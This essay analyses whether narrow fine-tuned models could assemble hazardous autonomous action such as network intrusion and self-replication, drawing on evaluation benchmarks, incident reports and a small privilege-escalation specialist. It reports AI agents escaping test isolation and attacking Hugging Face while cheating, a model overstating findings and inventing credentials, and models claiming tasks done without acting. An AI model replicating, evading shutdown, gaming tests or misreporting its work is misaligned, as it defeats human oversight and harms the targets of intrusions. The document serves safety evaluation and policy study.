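# Whether dangerous autonomous AI action can be assembled from narrow specialist models

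## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Hazardous autonomous action is a multi-step activity that an AI system carries out with little human direction and that could do serious harm. Examples include breaking into a computer network and self-replication, in which a system copies itself to new machines. Such activities use many skills in sequence. Some people think cheap models, each trained for a single job, can supply those skills. Others think the whole activity depends on general abilities to make sense of unfamiliar situations, plan, and work around unforeseen obstacles.

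### One intrusion, stage by stage

In 2017, human attackers stole personal records from the credit bureau Equifax, and the theft shows what such a sequence looks like. This account follows *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The Equifax breach began on March 10, when someone scanned the company's systems for a flaw in a common piece of web software that a US government team had publicized two days earlier. The scan found the flaw on the portal where customers dispute errors in their credit reports. The intruders got in using ready-made software of unknown origin, confirmed that they could run commands, and took nothing. From May 13, in what Equifax describes as a separate incident, attackers entered the same portal and searched the databases behind it. In one data store they found personal data along with unencrypted user names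 and passwords for other databases, which they used to move from the portal's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones. They then extracted data by running about 9,000 queries, only some of which returned personal records. Equifax noticed after about 76 days. The records covered at least 145.5 million people.

Of these stages, the survey hardly needs a general mind, since a scanner is an ordinary program. Entry with a ready-made tool needs little more, and GAO remarks that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack. Taking the data is repetitive work, though someone has to figure out how each unfamiliar database is laid out. The step from 3 databases to 51 is harder to classify. The attackers were looking for sensitive data, came across passwords, and saw that they gave access to other databases. That could count as understanding a new situation, or as a habit that any intruder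 picks up early (look for passwords, try them) and that a narrow model might learn.

Equifax also made the intrusion easier because it had not isolated its databases from one another and did not limit how often anyone could query them. A better-secured network would have presented more obstacles, so this case makes the idea that an intrusion is a series of routine tasks look somewhat stronger than it is.

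### Small and specialised are different things

A narrow specialist is a model, usually small, that a developer has trained further for one kind of task and does not expect to do well at others. A small generalist is a small or cheap model trained for general use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given date.

Much of the evidence blurs the first two. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model purely by size, as one that fits on a common consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The paper argues that software agents split complex goals into subtasks, and that "specialized or fine-tuned" small models can handle each one. But the models it cites in support differ in how specialized they are. Microsoft's Phi-2, with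 2.7 billion parameters, matches models of 30 billion on commonsense reasoning and writing code, which makes it a good small generalist. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which the paper credits with beating GPT-4o at calling software tools, is much closer to a specialist. Phi-2's scores show that small generalists have improved, but they are not evidence that a team of specialists could do the same work.

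Specialised models can be large, too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science of general-purpose AI, mentions reasoning systems specialised for mathematics, among them Google's Gemini Deep Think, that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. These systems are too large to run on a laptop. The word "general" is also ambiguous. The same report counts protein-structure predictors as general-purpose because people can adapt them to several biological tasks.

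An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, receive the result and act again. An AI agent is a model together with its scaffold.

Agentic reinforcement learning is training a model by letting it act over many steps in an environment and rewarding success. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set it against the older practice, in which a language model sees one prompt, gives one answer $a$ and receives one score. There, training maximises the expected score of a single response, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. In the agentic version the model observes only part of the state $s_t$ of its surroundings at each step $t$, chooses an action $a_t$ (some text, or the use of a tool), and the surroundings change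 as a result. Training now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the expected sum of rewards over all $T$ steps, where the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A step that earns nothing by itself can thus gain credit for what it makes possible later. This is why the method matters here. It offers a way to train planning and recovery, where recovery means noticing that a step has failed, working out why, and finding another route. And since the developer picks the environment, the same method could produce a broad agent or one that knows a single kind of job.

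### Three claims inside the word "decomposes"

People who say a dangerous activity can be broken into parts may mean any of three things, and evidence for the weakest claim is often mistaken for evidence of the strongest.

They may mean only that one can break the activity down into a list of component skills, abilities that an evaluator can test one at a time. This is nearly always possible. Anyone can list the stages of an attack once it is over, and evaluators have drawn up such lists for self-replication. But a list can include an entry like "decide what to do with what you have found", which sounds like a narrow skill but is a general ability.

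They may mean that a narrow specialist can supply each skill on the list. That is an empirical claim about every skill, including the awkward ones. If specialists can supply only nineteen of twenty skills, a person or another system has to supply the last, and that may be the difficult part.

Or they may mean that the specialists, once joined, carry out the whole activity. The joined system can fail even if every specialist passes its own test, because tests normally use clean inputs, while in a real attack each specialist after the first works from the previous one's output, including any errors. If a frontier model coordinates the specialists, a successful demonstration shows only that a generalist can use specialists, which few people doubt.

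### Who joins the parts

A system has to choose the next task, pass results along and decide when to stop. The planner is the part that chooses the next task, and it can be a person, fixed software or a model. The executor is the part that carries out the task, and it can be a model or ordinary software.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes two of these arrangements. In one, a language model directs the work and calls tools, and the paper suggests that a large model could do this with smaller models under it. In the other, dedicated controller code directs everything, so every language model in the system could be a small specialist. The second arrangement is the purest form of the specialist idea, but its controller code can follow only the branches its programmer thought of.

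Real operations mix the three. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored using Claude against roughly 30 organizations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Software tracked the state of each attack and moved it from phase to phase. Claude broke the work into tasks, and other instances of Claude did them without information about the wider campaign.

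Anthropic puts the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent. In one sequence it describes, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But this share measures effort, and a few minutes of judgement can matter more than hours of scanning. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results to keep false passwords from being treated as real in the next stage.

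The campaign is weak evidence about narrow specialists because a single general model filled all the technical roles. It does show that the tasks were separable enough for an executor to do them without information about their purpose.

### Misuse and action that no one asked for

The espionage campaign was misuse, because people wanted the harm and directed a system towards it. A system may also do harm that nobody requested. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents that were supposed to stay cut off from the internet gained access to it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

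These two situations differ in how much help the system gets. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the resources an actor needs to cause a harmful outcome to a ladder. A state or criminal organization already has much of the ladder in its expertise, money, infrastructure and access, so AI only has to add the missing rungs. A system that acts unasked has no sponsor to pick a promising target, buy what it lacks or tell it that its last result was nonsense, so it has to rely on whatever its surroundings contain.

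The agents had less help, but they still had some. OpenAI had given them a hacking task to start from, reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing power, and they also helped one another. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated parts of that work further. So a model coordinated the work in this case. It more or less had to be a model, because no one writes control software for an attack that no one intends. The agents also had no human director to correct them, and they spent days on an intrusion that, by OpenAI's account, did nothing for their scores.

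The specialist view is harder to defend for undirected action than for misuse, because a person misusing the specialists can do whatever they cannot. In undirected action, the system has to do its own planning and recovery. A collection of specialists will accomplish little by itself unless planning and recovery can also be trained as narrow skills.

### The two positions

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, makes the case briefly and well that specialist models can be dangerous. It describes progress in AI as "jagged", with models far ahead of people in some areas and well behind in others. If this continues, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology,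 not one resembling a general intelligence. The article says the same of damaging cyberattacks at scale. It makes an exception for loss of control, which it treats as depending on artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost everything humans can.

The biological example is a case of misuse, because an expert supplies the plan and most of the ladder. The article also uses "narrow" to mean limited to one domain, whereas a narrow specialist here is a model limited to one kind of task. A model that was superb at every part of network attack, including planning and recovery, would be narrow in the article's sense but would not be a narrow specialist.

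The article asserts that loss of control is linked to general intelligence but does not argue for the link. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so the definition includes some generality. The report names two requirements: a system must have capabilities that undermine control, such as autonomous planning, and it must use them, either because someone designed it to or because of unintended behaviour. Neither requires a system that can do almost everything. The Hugging Face incident did not meet the definition because OpenAI regained control, but it suggests that dangerous undirected action requires less than the article implies.

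A fuller case for specialists would begin with the point that agents already use only a small part of what a general model can do, because the scaffold and its prompts confine the model to a few repetitive jobs. A small model trained for those jobs should then suffice, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the running cost by the estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Eric Drexler's long-held picture of AI as many bounded services supports the same conclusion. Attack tools are also commodities, and Anthropic found that the espionage group had put its own development effort into connecting existing tools, with little into inventing new ones. Attackers can also abandon a target. A group that tries 30 organizations and gets into a handful does not need to recover from every obstacle, because it can move on to the next organization. A brittle system is therefore much more useful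 to such a group than to someone who has to succeed at one particular place.

The generalist side answers that the stages look separate only afterwards. During an attack, nobody knows which stage comes next or whether the last one really worked, and no specialist will have been trained for an obstacle that no one foresaw. Even *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that recommends small models as the default, sends complex multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long contexts to larger models. A long intrusion makes similar demands. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also acknowledges, as an objection, that large models have outperformed small ones trained from scratch for a particular language task. Highly capable general models did the work in both incidents above, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have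 a strong general model have little reason to build a team of weak ones.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a narrow model can recover from obstacles. Practice in enough simulated networks might teach it to do so if the obstacles in real networks are varied but finite, but if new kinds keep appearing, the model will need some other way to handle them.

The answer matters for policy. If specialists suffice, the main concern is a training method that is easy to share. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours (hours of work on a single specialised chip), while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In that case, monitoring only the few companies that can afford to develop a leading system would miss most of the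 danger. Nobody could recall the specialist models after their release, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that once weights are public, the risks spread irreversibly and safeguards are relatively easy to remove. It calls for tests in which evaluators deliberately retrain a model for misuse.

If specialists are not enough, the danger remains for a time with the strongest general models, and the companies that run them can still help reduce it through access controls and monitoring. How long that lasts is uncertain. Distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can transfer much of the teacher's ability with as few as 1,000 examples, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher. OpenAI expects many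 outside models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its July agents.

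## How evaluators break dangerous autonomy into separate skills

Self-replication is a useful test case for decomposition because researchers have both split it into component skills and attempted the whole task. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, provides one detailed list of these skills. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

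### From one feared event to 86 tasks

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. They start with an unwanted event, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and ask the same about each answer until they reach something they can test. In AISI's *RepliBench* benchmark, the unwanted event is a model copying itself across the internet, which would require four capabilities. The model would have to obtain resources (money or computing power) for its copies. It would have to obtain its own weights (its parameters) from wherever its developer guards them. It would have to replicate onto new compute by installing and starting itself there. Then it would have to persist, keeping its access and staying out of human control for a long time.

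These four domains divide into 20 task families, which contain 86 tasks. (The web page's main text gives 65, but a caption there and the paper both give 86.) In one family, the model signs up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to get past security of varying strength and copy a set of model weights to an outside server. In Recursive Replication, it must deploy a copy of itself that can do the same. AISI ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors.

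### How generous the scoring is

*RepliBench* reports pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. With $k=10$, the formula gives $p \approx 0.067$ for a score of 50 percent, so a model can reach 50 percent on a task that it fails in about 93 of 100 attempts.

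Allowing ten attempts suits a test meant to catch the first signs of an ability, and an attacker who can retry without penalty. It also assumes that every attempt starts fresh and that someone can tell which of the ten worked. Outside the laboratory, a clumsy attempt to steal weights may set off an alarm, and a cloud account suspended during one attempt stays suspended for the next.

Models did best at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a compute provider's website, choosing a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that banks run on new customers. They also struggled to get past more realistic protections around model weights and to set up a robust, lasting deployment from scratch.

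The identity check is good evidence for the specialist view. AISI expected scores on it to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the test, and some of the models were already using an image generator for part of the task. A specialist can therefore fill this gap in a general model's abilities. A lasting deployment seems different because the system has to anticipate and prepare for problems that might arise over weeks. AISI tested a related skill, building the infrastructure to control a network of machines, but it gave the model a fixed specification, so somebody had already done most of the thinking.

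The scores also mix ability with willingness. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action, some stopped early against instructions, and some refused once they noticed they were in a simulation. A low score may therefore understate what a model could do.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60 percent. These figures are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier result of 15 out of 20. An average also doesn't show which skills a model lacks. A model that always succeeded on seven of the eleven evaluations and never on the other four would score 64 percent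 and still be unable to replicate if all eleven skills were necessary.

The successes cluster in the early stages. The five top-scoring models of the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining compute and money than at replicating onto that compute and persisting there. A system with this profile could rent a server but might not be able to keep a copy of itself running on it. Someone who wanted it to spread could carry out the later stages for it, and *RepliBench* names human assistance as one way the whole capability might soon emerge. AISI has seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

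### What a component score licenses

AISI makes a careful claim for its list. If models cannot perform all these tasks, they probably cannot replicate autonomously. Write $R$ for replication and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ for the skills, and the claim rests on

$$R \Rightarrow S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n.$$

A model that lacks even one of the skills then lacks $R$. Developers can use this in what AISI calls an inability-based safety case, an argument that a system is safe because it is incapable of the harm. But having every skill does not imply $R$. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could self-replicate or would try to.

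Even inferring from a failed task that a model cannot replicate itself depends on the tree being right. A model that cannot pass an identity check will have trouble opening a bank account, but it does not need an account if it can break into somebody else's server. AISI allows for this by limiting its claim to the model of replication it considers.

The inference from success is weaker for several reasons. One is that the list may be incomplete, since none of its four headings covers the choice between routes, such as whether to earn money, trick someone out of it or take over a machine directly. The evaluator makes that choice before a task begins. In the terms used earlier, the tasks test executors and leave much of the planner's work to the task writers.

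Each task also begins from a prepared state. The model receives a goal, working tools and a situation in which an evaluator believes the goal can be reached. An agent outside a test would have to find out whether a server or website offered a way to reach its goal, and would sometimes spend days on one that did not. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and says a real replicator would have to complete several of those actions in sequence without being detected.

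AISI's RepliBench scores the skills as separate sub-tasks. No task begins with a model that has no money and ends with a copy that survives, so RepliBench can't show whether the machine a model rents in one domain would be big enough for the weights it steals in another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, objects that AISI never tests the skills in one pipeline. That is slightly too strong, because Recursive Replication requires each copy to repeat the job, which joins one round of deployment to the next.

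METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, which takes much more than making a single successful copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes METR's reasoning that misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developers did not intend) can do only limited damage as long as people can easily catch them and shut them down. Replication matters because it could remove that limit, but one copy on one server does little to remove it, since somebody can still switch the server off.

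### Replication with the access supplied

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has had models attempt the copying as one continuous task. In its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), the group tested two models. It counted a replication as successful if the new system was separate from the original, had the same functions and kept running afterwards. Some runs took more than 30 steps.

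Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 models. The agent ran in one container, a lightweight virtual machine. It had to obtain a second container, move its files there, install the necessary software, and start both the language model and its scaffold. The researchers gave it no procedure and deliberately left some required software off the list that came with its files, so that it had to notice the gap. Each model had ten trials, with a limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the model's size. A trial succeeded if the language model and scaffold were both running in the new container and responded to a greeting.

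Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B, about a quarter of its size, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in three. The smaller models are still generalists rather than narrow specialists.

The agents had a good deal of help. The prompt gave them the address of a login service and the credentials for it, and the service then provided a new machine with a suitable GPU, so the domain of obtaining resources was reduced to a couple of web requests. The weights were in a folder the agents could read, and nobody tried to remove the copy afterwards. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another replication benchmark, similarly argues that such experiments often leave out persistence and give too little weight to real constraints, such as the cost of compute and the limited amount of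 text a model can take in at once.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan say their result challenges OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on separate replication tasks and reported that the models could do few of the important ones. They suspect that the scaffolds in those tests failed to bring out the models' full ability. This may be part of the explanation, but easier tasks would also explain the difference. DeepMind's version of the first step used Google's cloud service, while the Fudan group built a simplified imitation on its local network. The Fudan task was harder in another respect, because its agents had to copy themselves, while agents in the earlier tests had to install another, smaller model. Success on an end-to-end task doesn't show that an earlier component failure was wrong unless the parts are equally difficult, because a whole task made of easy parts can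 be easier than one hard part.

The study's data can't show whether replication draws on general ability or on narrower skill with the command line. Success rates correlated about as closely with models' average scores on LiveBench, a broad benchmark (0.69), as with their coding scores alone (0.70), and models that are good at one category tend to be good at the others. The agents did recover from setbacks, and Llama 3.3-70B resolved about 90 percent of the obstacles it met. Most of these were ordinary software installation problems, such as a missing program or a misused command. A developer could plausibly collect examples of nearly all of them and train a small model on those.

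### Replication that starts with a break-in

The Palisade experiments removed the biggest help, the supplied login. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get credentials for the server running it, take control of that server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. In the runs with open-weight models, the agent copied its own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's weights instead.

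The table tracks seven models through the first break-in, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The counts come from Air and colleagues.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control of server | Weights copied | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |
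| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Success at the early stages is a poor predictor of success at the end. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but produced a working replica only twice. AISI also found that models are stronger at the early stages, though its early stage was renting a server rather than breaking into one.

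The models also failed at different steps. The researchers had told the open-weight agents to hand the copying to a second agent after taking control, because one session could not hold the text from both jobs. Qwen3.5-122B had its largest drop at this handoff, where no second agent started in half of the 30 runs that reached it. Qwen3.6-27B made the handoff in 27 of 28 runs but later failed to start the copied model in 11. Claude Opus 4.5 would usually pass a checklist item for starting the server, since it got a server program running on the target in 26 runs, but the replica answered queries in only 6 of those.

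Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the handoff mostly to agents running out of context and file transfers timing out, which they distinguish from limits of capability. That distinction is doubtful, because an agent that starts a transfer of more than 100 gigabytes has to plan for the time it will take and arrange its work so that it does not lose track halfway. The generalist side would say that a list of technical skills leaves out exactly these small acts of planning and recovery.

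Newer models were much better at the whole task. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the success rate rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33 percent, which the paper describes as matching GPT-5.4, though with 48 and 36 runs the true rates could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B falls to 27 percent and Qwen3.5-122B falls from 19 to 7 percent, but someone intent on misuse could probably remove the refusals.

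The researchers then tested whether the replicas could keep copying themselves. In a single demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, exploiting a different kind of flaw at each. In repeated laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent at the first target, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third.

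The population METR describes grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. If a copy attacks $n$ targets and succeeds against each with probability $q$, the population grows when $nq > 1$. At 6 percent a copy would need 17 targets, and at 33 percent it would need 4. The rates would be far lower against real systems, but an unreliable replicator can still spread if vulnerable machines are plentiful, just as the espionage group could fail against most of its targets and still succeed. Air and colleagues expect the supply of targets to be the main limit, because a server has to be reachable, exploitable and equipped with suitable GPUs. They did not test whether an agent could find such servers.

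Their agents still had a lot of help. The prompt named the target, and every target had no defences, one planted flaw that was easy to exploit, and login details stored where that flaw would expose them. For the run across three continents, the researchers set up each machine in advance so that the same name led to the next target. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts made similar points, and adds that the models reproduced because the researchers told them to, not because they decided to.

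A cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* found the result fairly unremarkable, since malware has been copying itself between machines for decades. An ordinary computer worm is a very narrow specialist that replicates without understanding anything, so replication alone does not require general ability. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, points out that worms such as WannaCry exploited flaws fixed in advance, so defenders could stop them by patching those flaws. The paper's own worm runs open-weight language models on the machines it has taken over and works out a separate attack for each new target. The language model lets the worm continue when the next machine differs from the last, but whether that requires a generalist is still disputed.

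None of these experiments settles whether narrow specialist models can be combined to produce dangerous autonomous action. The Palisade team did not fine-tune any model for replication, and its Qwen models, like those in the Fudan study, are small generalists. The closest thing to a division of labour was a handoff between two agents running the same model, which people had designed beforehand. A direct test would give the same targets to models trained separately for break-in, transfer and deployment, with ordinary software passing results between them.

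### What the rules measure

The choices regulators and companies make about which models to scrutinize lean towards one side of this dispute or the other. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The presumption makes sense if danger comes with general ability and general ability comes with computing power.

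A small specialist would fall far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$. Fine-tuning a small model for one job takes a few GPU-hours and adds roughly $10^{19}$ operations, a millionth of the threshold. A true specialist might also fall outside the Act's category of general-purpose models, because the definition requires significant generality. The presumption applies to each model separately, so the training compute of ten specialists working together is not combined.

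Even among generalist models, size predicts performance imperfectly. In the Fudan study, a 32-billion-parameter model did as well as a 123-billion-parameter one, and in the Palisade study, a newer 27-billion-parameter model did better than an older 122-billion-parameter one. Differences in training explain much of this, and total compute only partly reflects those differences.

Companies that build frontier models write their own policies, which mostly set thresholds by type of danger. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version drops it from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise moved replication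 from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Both companies made these changes while measured replication ability was rising fastest. The changes are easier to defend if replication is only a combination of other skills, such as hacking, that the companies test separately, but that defence depends on the assumption that testing each skill will reveal the danger of combining them.

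OpenAI's 2025 framework kept cybersecurity as a tracked category. A model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or just the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. This kind of threshold can therefore cover a specialist that a compute threshold would miss. However, it binds only the company that adopts it, and only for that company's own models, so it doesn't apply to someone who downloads Qwen3.6-27B and trains it further for break-ins.

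## What small specialists can do in coding, browsing and exploitation

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), Normann, Happe and colleagues in Vienna trained a small open-weight model, with 4 billion parameters, to perform privilege escalation, the stage of an intrusion in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it. The training cost about $121. The model succeeded in 93.3 percent of attempts on a Linux benchmark, compared with 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers have released the model publicly.

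### How developers make a specialist

A narrow specialist starts as a small general-purpose model. Normann and colleagues chose Qwen3 4B, which its developer had already trained on a large body of text and taught to follow instructions. It succeeded in 40.8 percent of attempts before they trained it further. "Narrow" therefore describes only what the later training added, and anything a specialist does outside its training tasks draws on the base model's general knowledge.

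Developers of specialists rarely retrain the whole network. They usually freeze its weights $W$ and learn a small correction,

$$W' = W + \alpha AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xOffense*, put the saving at more than 99 percent of the parameters that would otherwise need training. One copy of the base model can also serve many corrections, one for each job, as Normann and colleagues point out. A team of ten specialists would then need little more memory than one, which removes a practical objection to building such a team.

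In the first round of training, the small model learned to reproduce 2,000 records of a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, breaking into practice machines. Normann and colleagues wrote software that generates these machines with ten kinds of weakness, such as reused passwords or badly set permissions, and varies the details each time. This method, called distillation, requires a capable generalist to train the specialist, but the specialist can then run without it.

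The students' success depended heavily on what the training examples contained. In some records, the teacher had seen the solution in advance, which made its work shorter and tidier. Students trained on those records succeeded on 65.2 percent of new practice machines, compared with 73.2 percent for students whose teacher had worked without the solution. Removing the teacher's written reasoning from the unaided records lowered the 73.2 percent success rate to 56.4 percent. The unaided records probably worked better because they show how to search and what to do after a wrong guess, and the student will have to do both.

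In the second round the model practises on its own. It makes several attempts at the same machine, eight in this case, and a program scores each one: $+1$ for full control and $-1$ for failure, with a bonus of at most 0.1 for speed and a penalty of 0.05 for malformed commands. No failure can outscore a success. Training then compares each attempt's score $R_i$ with the average for its group of $G$ attempts,

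$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

and makes the actions in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores are nearly identical and the model learns almost nothing, which is why the worked examples come first. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will have at least one success in only about 8 percent of groups of eight, since $1-0.99^8 \approx 0.08$. At a success rate of 40 percent, 98 percent of groups contain one. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an occasional success dependable, but it does little where the model never succeeds.

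### Why the method needs an automatic check

Privilege escalation suits this training because success is easy to verify. Each practice machine holds a secret that only a user with full control can read, and the secret changes with every attempt. A model that merely claims to have succeeded, as Claude sometimes did during the espionage campaign, gets no reward. The check takes almost no compute and needs no human judge, and the machine can be reset after each attempt.

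Much ordinary programming has the same property, because a developer can run a program against tests. Normann and colleagues suggest that reproducing software crashes and checking repairs would also suit their method. Other parts of an intrusion have no secret to read at the end. An attacker has to judge whether a target is worth another day's work, or whether a strange result means progress, and it is hard to write a program that grades those judgements. Even within privilege escalation, the researchers found no reliable way to score partial progress across different kinds of weakness, so their reward depended on the outcome of the whole attempt.

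Even when the check is sound, the model may not learn the intended skill. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds (a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues), the model began trying familiar exploits before it had seen any evidence that they applied. Its success on fresh machines peaked at 90 percent and fell to 75 percent by the end of training, while its success on the training machines stayed high. Success on fresh machines declined somewhat under every version of the reward. The researchers kept the model saved at step 300 of 1,000, because further training was improving its performance on the training machines but reducing it on fresh ones.

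### The privilege-escalation result

The value of a specialist's score depends on whether the comparison model was current, how closely the test resembled the training, who supplied the starting point and the goal, and whether the model acted or only wrote answers. The Vienna study does well on several of these. Its tests ran in April and May 2026 against models that were then recent, and the models typed real commands into running machines. Each model attempted each of 12 scenarios ten times.

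| Model | Trained for this task | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, worked examples only | Yes | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, examples and reinforcement learning | Yes | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | No | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100% |

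The specialist beat a model nearly eight times its size that had not been trained for the task. It also beat Claude, by 78.3 to 66.7 percent, when Normann and colleagues allowed only five rounds, presumably because it had learned where to look first. Conventional software does much worse on the same benchmark, so the small model can do something that existing attack programs could not. One automated planner found a route in only 1 of the 12 scenarios, and earlier work put traditional tools at 8 to 25 percent. A professional tester managed about 75 percent with roughly five minutes for each scenario, though under different rules.

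Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs out of the training data and searched the data for leaks. But ten of the 12 scenarios used kinds of weakness that were also in the training data, and the model succeeded on all 100 attempts at those ten. It also succeeded on every attempt at an eleventh scenario that had no direct counterpart in training, but so did the untrained base model, so we learn little from that result.

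The twelfth scenario tested a kind of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. It involved Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The specialist succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, or 3 of 10 with three times as many rounds, while Gemma 4 31B, with no special training, succeeded in all 10. In every failed attempt, the specialist found that it had access to Docker but could not use it to take control of the machine, and it spent its remaining rounds on actions that were not working.

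The headline score thus depends heavily on how many unfamiliar weaknesses the test includes. If $u$ is the share of scenarios from unpractised families, and the specialist succeeds every time on familiar ones and 20 percent of the time on the others, its overall success rate is

$$1 - 0.8u.$$

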